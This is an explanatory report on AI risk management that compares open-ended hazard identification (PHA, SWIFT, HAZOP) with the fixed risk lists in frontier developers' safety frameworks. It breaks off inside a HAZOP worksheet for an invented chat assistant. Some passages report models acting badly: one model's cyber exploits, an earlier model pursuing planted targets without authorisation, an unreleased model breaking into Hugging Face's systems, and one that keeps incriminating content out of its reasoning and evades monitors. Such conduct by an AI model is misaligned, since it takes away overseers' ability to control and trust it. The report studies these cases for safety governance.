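# Open-ended hazard identification and fixed risk lists in AI risk management

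## What hazard identification is and where it sits in managing AI risk

Hazard identification is the step in risk management where people look for ways a system could cause harm, before they estimate how likely each one is or decide what to do about it. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, usually by working methodically through a description of the system. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly pick a few categories of severe harm in advance instead, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, and test their models against those.

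A short, fixed list concentrates scarce expert effort on the worst potential outcomes and gives outsiders something definite to check. An open-ended search that starts from the system can find harms nobody had listed, but it takes more work and produces longer, messier results. How much each approach finds in practice is partly an empirical question, and it is harder to discuss because standards bodies use the word "risk" in two senses.

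### The terms, with an example

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that anyone can use. The assistant has long-term memory, which means the software stores notes about each user and feeds them into later conversations. A second model, a classifier, scans conversations and flags users who seem to be in distress. A human review team receives the flags and can read the conversation, restrict what the assistant does for that user, or send details of a crisis line. A release team ships updates to the assistant, the memory and the classifier, sometimes several in a month.

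Most of the definitions come from two international bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). The plainest set is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". In the example, one hazard is a set of stored notes from a bad month in a user's life, which the assistant still treats as current. The notes hurt nobody while they sit in a database. A hazardous situation begins when a person comes into contact with the hazard, as when the user returns, low again, and starts a conversation. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the assistant building on the old notes in its reply and agreeing that things are hopeless.

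ISO also has a general risk vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). It defines an event as an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and according to a note, this can include something expected that does not happen. If a flag at the chat company never reaches the review team, that is an event in this sense, and a tester who looks only at what the assistant writes would not see it.

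The two vocabularies define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the old notes, the probability depends on how often users in a bad state encounter them, how often a reply then goes wrong, and how often a reviewer steps in soon enough. The general vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad and would include a late product launch. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their overall structure from the general standards but prefer Guide 51 for the content because it puts the protection of life and physical integrity first. That seems the right choice for systems like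 the chat assistant.

Risk identification is the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". It covers sources, events, causes and possible consequences, and it can draw on historical data, theory, expert opinion and the needs of the people affected. Hazard identification is the part concerned with sources of harm, though most methods identify several of these elements at once. Ziosi and colleagues separate hazards such as high voltage, which have a harmful property of their own, from sources such as unclear decision authority, which create risk only through the way an organisation works. If nobody at the chat company knows whether the review team can hold back an update after a run of alarming conversations, that uncertainty is a risk source that testing the model will not reveal.

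### The stages of risk management

Ziosi and colleagues arrange the work in five stages, adapted from ISO's general standard. The right-hand column below follows the old-notes hazard through them.

| Stage | What people do | For the old notes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk | Put the memory feature and the review team in scope; decide how much harm to users is too much |
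| Identification | Find and describe hazards, events, causes and consequences | Write down that old notes can shape replies to a user in distress |
| Analysis | Estimate likelihood and severity | Compare replies with and without the notes; count how often the classifier misses a bad exchange |
| Evaluation | Compare the estimate with the criteria | Judge whether the company can accept that rate |
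| Mitigation | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable | Make notes expire, or keep them out of flagged conversations |

The labels vary between documents. In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, identification, analysis and evaluation together make up "risk assessment", and the last stage is "treatment", which also includes buying insurance or knowingly keeping a risk. ISO/IEC count hazard identification as part of risk analysis. The difference matters mainly because a company using ISO 31000's terms can truthfully report a thorough "risk analysis" without having searched for hazards, which ISO/IEC's definition would require.

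Older industries and AI developers differ most visibly in risk evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation criterion that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This criterion limits risk directly. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify a likelihood or a severity. Someone also has to choose the capabilities before setting the thresholds, so the criterion already depends on the results of hazard identification, or of whatever was done in its place.

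### Why an omission carries through

Every stage after identification works on what identification produced. ISO (2009) stated in the previous edition of its standard that if an organisation fails to identify a risk at this stage, its further analysis will leave that risk out. Suppose nobody at the chat company writes down the old-notes hazard. Testers then have no reason to compare replies with and without the notes, so nobody measures the difference or sets a limit on it. The release team has no limit to check, and it ships the update with every box on the form ticked.

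Mistakes at the other stages are easier to catch. If an analyst puts the likelihood of a harm ten times too low, a reviewer can see the figure and challenge it, but an omitted hazard leaves no figure to challenge. According to a note in the vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, residual risk, meaning the risk left after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". The total may therefore exceed what a company reports, by an amount that nobody has estimated. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. A claim of safety therefore depends on how well hazards were recognised beforehand.

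The 2018 edition of ISO's standard drops the 2009 warning and puts more emphasis on repetition. ISO describes the process as iterative in practice and asks for monitoring and review at every stage, so a hazard missed the first time can still be identified later. The chat company might learn about the old notes from a complaint and take them through all five stages in the next round. A safeguard built for one hazard can also happen to cover another. The classifier may flag some users whom the old notes have made worse, even if nobody foresaw that the notes could do this. But nobody will have tested the classifier on those conversations, so the company won't know how many it catches.

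Waiting for complaints may mean that someone gets hurt before a hazard is identified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or very large, which would leave little room to learn gradually from accidents, as older industries did. ISO/IEC also warn that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. Databases of AI incidents help somewhat, but many depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they may contain the cases that drew the most public attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

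### Fixing the search and fixing the findings

AI developers set out much of this work in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first such policy followed that September. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The commitments open with a promise to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Leading developers were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published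 frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most of these cover two to four domains of risk, by the count of Stelling and colleagues. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, while IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026 and a fifth after that, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records new or fuller frameworks from five leading developers as American and European legal deadlines approached.

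Safety engineers, like AI developers, often use lists. ISO/IEC suggest that a safety standard might include an annex of known hazards for the product it covers. Teams that carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each part of a design. A related method, the structured what-if technique, uses prompts such as timing and amount.

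Open-ended hazard identification settles the method beforehand and leaves the findings open, whereas a fixed list settles what may count as a finding. For example, applying the guideword "no" to the flags that pass from the classifier to the review team makes the people in the room ask what happens if no flag arrives. Applying "timing" makes them ask what happens if a flag arrives after the user has logged off. The answer may or may not be a kind of harm that anyone had named before. A category in a safety framework limits the kind of answer. A tester who examines the assistant for help with cyberattacks may learn a great deal about cyberattacks, some of it surprising, but a late flag is outside the scope of the test. If the tester notices one anyway, there is no threshold to compare it with, and perhaps nobody whose job it is to hear about it.

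Actual procedures fall between open-ended search and a fixed list. In one arrangement that ISO/IEC describe for product safety, the committee that writes a standard assesses specific, known hazards, and manufacturers then show that they comply. In another, manufacturers assess hazards they identify themselves, as the standards for machinery and medical devices require. The first arrangement is close to a fixed list, which may be reasonable for a product with a long accident history. AI frameworks also have open-ended parts. Meta names certain catastrophic outcomes, and its staff map the causal pathways that could lead to each one, so the search is open-ended within those outcomes but does not extend beyond them.

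Several research groups have published large taxonomies of AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, write that taxonomies can reduce blind spots but can also give a misleading sense of completeness. A team can use a taxonomy as a set of prompts to search for hazards ("could anything like this happen with our memory feature?"), or it can treat the same taxonomy as a boundary, marking each entry as absent or present and stopping at the end.

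Even an open-ended search has limits. A HAZOP team can apply guidewords only to the parts of the system in front of it, and it can recognise only what its members know enough to recognise. Scope is another limit, since ISO lets an organisation set specific inclusions and exclusions during planning. If the chat company leaves the release team out of scope, the HAZOP team won't apply guidewords to the way updates ship. The definition of harm also limits the search. Guide 51's definition covers health, property and the environment. It includes the case where the old notes push a user towards self-injury, but it may not include the case where a user's private notes turn up in a stranger's conversation.

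## How fixed risk lists work in developers' frameworks

When a developer puts a category such as cyberattack on its list, its staff describe how the harm could come about (the threat model), set a capability threshold, and test new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company needs certain safeguards in place before release. For example, in August and September 2026, OpenAI took a model, GPT-6 Astra, through all of these steps for the cybersecurity category of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

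### One category from start to finish

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The framework covers only "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

For each risk area, OpenAI staff write a threat model, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves it. Cybersecurity has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At this level, OpenAI worries about a much greater volume of familiar attacks. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems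 without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, then checks what they suggest with more expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and red-teaming by experts (deliberate attempts to get harmful behaviour out of a model). The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the real threshold. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra scored below the indicative threshold, which OpenAI had set using an empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admitted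 that setting it was difficult.

In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorized the answers, because in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but offering no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, though that build lacked some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

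Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI doesn't define "many". OpenAI still placed Astra at the Critical level, so the vague wording didn't prevent a cautious classification in this case.

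OpenAI introduced the safeguards in stages. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records the first decision, on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. The Preparedness Framework is stricter and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It introduced the new controls when Astra was already in development, and it continued the work that complied with them.

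When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it was confident enough to plan a release. It had prepared for two routes to harm, a malicious user and a model that acts without authorisation. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. To counter unauthorised action, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also tested for such action by planting tempting targets in a simulated environment. Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

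Finally, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a remaining weakness the same day: Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating content out of its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

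### What five developers list

Other frameworks have a similar structure. According to METR, their shared elements include full testing of a model's capabilities, set times for evaluation, and conditions for halting development. The risk lists they start from vary more.

OpenAI has two lists, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The entries for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework refer to the 2025 editions, though Google DeepMind and Meta have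 since issued newer versions.

| Developer and document | What it lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical capability; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
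| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
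| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control |

Every developer in the table lists biological and chemical weapons, but they categorize risks from the model's own conduct differently. One company's "loss of control" category includes risks that another splits between misalignment and automated research.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assesses a longer list of seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation, self-replication, and collusion. It considers the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the model's abilities. But the list is still fixed, and none of the seven areas covers the chat company's late flag.

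### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI and Meta publish the criteria a risk must meet to be listed. Meta's 2025 framework has four: the outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI says draws partly on Meta's, replaces "catastrophic" with "severe" and adds a fifth criterion, that the risk be measurable.

Suppose users in distress come to rely on the invented chat company's assistant. They talk to it every night and stop calling friends, and some no longer mention their worst thoughts to anyone else. OpenAI's five tests apply to this ordinary hazard as follows.

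1. Plausible: staff must be able to identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. There is a clear path to the death of one person, who confides only in the assistant and gets a bad reply during a crisis. The hazard passes if harms to many separate people can add up to severe harm.
2. Measurable: staff must be able to build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm. The hazard may well fail here. Reliance grows over weeks and depends on the memory feature and on what else is going on in the user's life. OpenAI does test how Astra handles emotional reliance in difficult conversations with under-18s, but those tests score the model's replies and can't show how many teenagers come to depend on it. A long study of users could, but that isn't an evaluation of a model's capability.
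3. Severe: the threat model must reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or the equivalent in money. A single death falls far short. If the assistant had 100 million users, and reliance led to one extra death or grave injury for every 50,000 of them, the total would be 2,000, which is enough. OpenAI doesn't specify whether harms to unconnected people, perhaps over several years, count together.
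4. Net new: the outcome must be out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that actor, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. People became attached to chatbots before 2021, so a broad description of the hazard fails. A narrower one might pass, such as a confidant that millions of people can talk to at any hour, at almost no cost, and that keeps notes on what they tell it.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm must be felt at once, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Reliance develops slowly, and the company could shorten the assistant's memory or have a reviewer step in, so reliance as such fails. Death can't be undone, so the hazard passes if staff define the outcome as death.

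Whether a hazard passes the tests depends heavily on how someone words it beforehand. The tests suit attacks in which an identifiable actor harms many people at once. A harm spread thinly over many users can pass only if someone adds up the cases and describes the outcome in terms that fit the tests.

OpenAI can still address a problem that fails the tests. The company trains Astra not to encourage dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and ChatGPT prompts teenagers to take breaks during long sessions. But the Preparedness Framework sets no capability threshold at which worsening reliance would delay a release, so staff who wanted a delay would have to argue for it without one.

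The measurability test can also keep harms off a list even when everyone agrees they are severe. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to a set of "research categories", where staff study a risk further before deciding whether to track it. It did so partly because fissile material is hard to obtain and partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI may be right that its models add little to the danger, but its inability to run the tests is weak evidence for that.

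### Persuasion goes and manipulation arrives

Persuasion was on OpenAI's tracked list until the 2025 revision, which the company presented in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that it already had rules against political manipulation and teams investigating influence operations. It also said that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion, but didn't name the criterion they fail. Severity is a reasonable guess, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a propaganda campaign, and so is novelty, since such campaigns existed long before 2021.

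Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back as one of the four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. This is a compliance document, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework also sets a much lower bar for harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

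Manipulation doesn't go through the rest of the chain. Cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control each have three tiers of increasing model ability, and the top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than evaluation before release. That is a fair point about influence operations, which may be visible only when many accounts act together, but the category still has no level of ability that would stop a release.

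The new category probably wouldn't cover the users who rely on the assistant either. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and coordinated campaigns as examples, but nobody at the chat company is running a campaign. The "single incident" wording also fits poorly, because 60 deaths in 60 separate households over a year would be hard to describe as one incident. OpenAI's definition isn't limited to that figure, so staff could include such a case, but they aren't required to look for it.

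### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list is partly meant to leave things out. Few people can judge whether a biological design is dangerous or whether an attack on a browser is new, and the harms they work on could kill thousands before anyone could correct a mistake. OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. The cyber assessment of Astra alone required four public benchmarks, two internal ones, several long attacks under expert supervision, and an outside lab. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. No developer could devote that much effort to each of a hundred hazards, and one that divided its effort equally among them would test all of them badly.

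A fixed list also allows repeated measurement. In an OpenAI test of attacks on software like that in its own systems, Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against ten. A series of such results gives early warning that a threshold is getting close. Brainstorming about hazards produces different results each time, and a longer list might only mean that the group spent more time on it. But benchmarks become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because models had saturated them, and it dropped a biology test partly because a variable name revealed how many of the answers were correct.

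Outsiders can compare companies more easily when their risk lists overlap. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, so a critic can compare the safeguards each company attaches to it. If each developer reported only the risks it had found in its own search, differences between the reports could reflect the models, the products or just how thoroughly staff had searched.

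A promise to act if something worrying turns up is almost impossible to enforce, whereas a written threshold gives outsiders a claim to check.

 

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such a check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the threshold was written down, METR could state a specific concern rather than only a general unease.

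A company can keep its list of risks and still weaken the promises attached to it, though a fixed list makes such changes easier to notice. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

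### Where the lists stop

Most thresholds describe what a model can do or help someone do, and have little to do with the product around it. OpenAI does apply its Preparedness Framework to significant changes in deployment, including major new features, if they could plausibly bring a system to a threshold. If the chat company had the same policy, adding long-term memory might prompt a new assessment. Staff would then ask whether memory makes the assistant better at biology, hacking or AI research, but would have no reason to ask how old notes affect a user in distress.

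Anthropic's category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is a partial exception. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about this category through eight claims, the seventh of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This claim addresses completeness unusually directly, but it covers only the routes to one kind of catastrophe and not the choice of categories.

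During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's list included cyberattacks, and its 2025 framework even mentions models that bypass the sandboxes meant to contain them, but this had not settled which test environments needed monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

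In August OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that goes beyond the Preparedness Framework and better reflects the environments in which models operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets a long-term goal of making structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, follows the stages of a model's life, from containment during research to monitoring after release. Organising the work by stage could protect against some unlisted hazards, since a sandbox restricts a model whether or not anyone has identified the hazard, but it would not help someone who has come to depend on a chat assistant that is working as designed.

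Developers also explain little about what they leave out. OpenAI chooses its categories through a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. It explains why it has moved or dropped categories, but neither of its frameworks lists the other candidates that staff considered and rejected. Anthropic notes that catastrophic risks aren't its only concern, and it sensibly leaves others to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But a reader who doesn't find emotional reliance in these frameworks can't tell whether staff judged it too mild, found it too hard to measure, handed it to another team, or never discussed it.

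## Preliminary hazard analysis and HAZOP step by step

The US military's system safety standard requires contractors to record every hazard they identify, even those they judge minor. If the chat company kept such a record, an outsider with access to it could look up what staff had decided about emotional reliance. Preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) is a broad review that produces this kind of record before a detailed design exists. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) usually comes later and examines the design piece by piece.

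### Preliminary hazard analysis

The military standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. An amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now current, but the definitions and tables here come from the 2012 text. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. The word "unintentional" fits poorly with malicious users, who feature heavily in AI developers' lists.

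A contractor starts with a preliminary hazard list, while the system is still a concept with little design. Staff examine the concept and read material on similar systems, such as accident reports, old hazard records and test documents. Each entry needs only a short description of the hazard and its causes. The chat company could compile its list from a description of how the assistant, memory, classifier, review team and release process fit together, plus user complaints and published incidents at other companies.

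The contractor then works through the PHA's 20 prompts about possible sources of a mishap. Some, such as ordnance and life support, don't apply to a chat assistant. Others apply with little change, including interfaces, off-the-shelf components, operating modes, human error and emergency procedures. For software, the contractor has to consider commands that the system gives inadvertently, fails to give, or gives at the wrong time or in the wrong magnitude.

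The team gives each hazard an initial risk code, which combines a severity category, from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible), with a probability level, from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable). In between come B (Probable), C (Occasional) and D (Remote). Each code belongs to one of four risk levels:

| Risk level | Codes |
|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
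| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E |

A single death or a loss of $10 million is enough for a Catastrophic rating. Critical (2) covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal (3) means at least one lost working day or a loss above $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. It was hard for emotional reliance to meet the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it could be included in a PHA on the basis of one plausible death.

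The full hazard record has 18 general fields, among them the system mode, the person responsible for action, the method of verification and the name of whoever accepted the risk. A shortened worksheet for the chat company might begin like this:

| Hazard | Causal factor | Possible mishap | Initial risk | Possible mitigation | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from a bad month still shape replies | Notes have no expiry date | The assistant agrees that things are hopeless and the user self-harms | 1C, High | Make notes expire; keep them out of flagged conversations | 1D, Serious |
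| The classifier misses distress after the assistant changes | The release team retests the classifier only when the classifier itself changes | No reviewer steps in during a crisis | 1C, High | Block each release until the classifier passes its tests with the new assistant | 1D, Serious |
| One user's notes appear in another user's conversation | An account merge copies the wrong memory | A stranger learns private details | 2C, Serious | Store notes so that the software can open only one user's at a time | 2D, Medium |

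The letter C in the first row depends on whether the team assesses the risk for one user or for the whole service. Suppose the old notes would contribute to five deaths among 100 million users over the life of the service. Each user would then face a one in 20 million chance. The Department of Defense generally treats anything below one in a million as Improbable, so the code would be 1E, or Medium. For the whole service, five deaths fit the description "will occur several times", which makes the code 1C, or High. The standard has separate descriptions for a single item and for a fleet, so both readings are legitimate, but a company that published only the per-user code would look much safer.

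The third row's severity is based on monetary loss because the scale has no entry for lost privacy. The Department of Defense counts fines and penalties as part of monetary loss, so a leak that would cost the company $2 million in fines is Critical. A leak that injured nobody and cost little would rank as Negligible, however much the user minded. The Department of Defense allows programmes to adapt the categories with formal approval, and the chat company would probably need to do so.

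The contractor chooses mitigations in order of preference: removing the hazard through design, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures and training. A help page telling users that old notes may affect replies would belong in the last group. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on this group for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. A team cannot mark a hazard as eliminated on the basis of warnings or training.

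The process produces a worksheet and a decision by a named person. An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree, but the chat company's users have no such representative.

### A lighter method: SWIFT

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) goes into more detail than a PHA needs to, but takes less work than a full HAZOP. ASEMS Online's *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, recommends a team of four to eight people, who look at a whole system or subsystem and ask "what if" questions under headings such as operating errors, maintenance, outside influences and emergencies. The team might ask what happens if a well-known person's suicide is in the news and distress flags triple overnight, or if an update ships late on a Friday, when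 few reviewers are working. The leader holds back a checklist until the team runs out of ideas, because people tend to rely on it when they can see it. The team logs each question with its consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendations.

The ministry's guidance applies both SWIFT and HAZOP to one example, a tanker refuelling a ship at sea. The SWIFT log includes a collision in heavy seas, an operator connecting the hose to the wrong tank, and an emergency manoeuvre during the transfer. The HAZOP log includes a pump running against a closed valve and fuel siphoning backwards when someone disconnects the hose. Both include a burst hose. In these examples, SWIFT directed attention to the weather and the crew's mistakes, while HAZOP kept it close to the flow of fuel. The logs are teaching examples with only a few rows each, so they can't show which method finds more hazards.

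SWIFT is quick partly because the team can skip areas it already understands. This also makes it hard for later reviewers to spot what the team forgot to ask, since they have no formal structure to check the log against.

### Where HAZOP came from

HAZOP began at ICI, a British chemical company that was scaling up its plants rapidly in the early 1960s. One new plant took about three years to reach full capacity (Crawley, 2018, *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*). ICI had also compared the ways its staff reviewed designs and concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who was in the team (ASEMS Online, *HAZOP*).

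ICI already had a technique called critical examination, which it used on management decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant and found many hazards and operating problems that ICI would not otherwise have foreseen, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. Kletz, who wrote the first book on HAZOP, sometimes gets the credit for inventing it. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes a team of three who met three days a week for four months, or roughly 150 person-days for one plant. Crawley dates the study to 1964, while Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* dates the basis of the method to 1963.

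HAZOP spread after an accident at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people. In 1974, shortly after the accident, ICI tutors taught the first course for outsiders, which was full. A guide followed in 1977. Oil companies adopted HAZOP next, followed by the food and water industries, which used it mainly to look for contamination.

### The procedure

*Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC 61882, 2016) sets out the modern procedure. A trained leader runs the sessions, preferably with a recorder, and the team includes specialists from several disciplines.

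1. The team divides the system into nodes, which IEC calls "parts". A node can be a pipe, a signal, a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract. It has to be small enough for the team to state what it is for, and complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes.
2. The team states the node's design intent, meaning the range of behaviour that the designer wants or has specified.
3. The team expresses the intent through parameters ("properties" in IEC's text), such as flow, temperature, arrival time or the content of a message.
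4. The leader combines each parameter with each relevant guideword to suggest a deviation from the intent.
5. For each credible deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and the recorder notes any action and who should take it.

IEC gives seven basic guidewords: "no", "more", "less", "as well as" (something extra), "part of" (something missing), "reverse" and "other than" (complete substitution). Four more deal with time and order: "early", "late", "before" and "after". A team can add its own, but only before the examination starts. The guidewords are meant to make people think of things they otherwise wouldn't, so a leader who just reads out combinations in a monotone wastes them. Crawley adds that the leader should not supply the answers, even if they have seen the same problem at another plant.

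### One node of the chat assistant

Take the flag that passes from the classifier to the review team. Its design intent might be: "Within five minutes of the classifier detecting distress, one flag reaches an on-duty reviewer, with the correct account and the conversation so far." The parameters include the number of flags, their arrival time, the user's identity and the content. Four deviations fill the first part of the worksheet:

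| Guideword and deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No: no flag arrives | The classifier misses distress expressed in slang; the queue software fails | No reviewer looks, and the assistant carries on alone | The assistant gives crisis-line details if a user mentions suicide | Test the classifier on slang; send a dummy flag every few minutes and alert staff if it goes missing |
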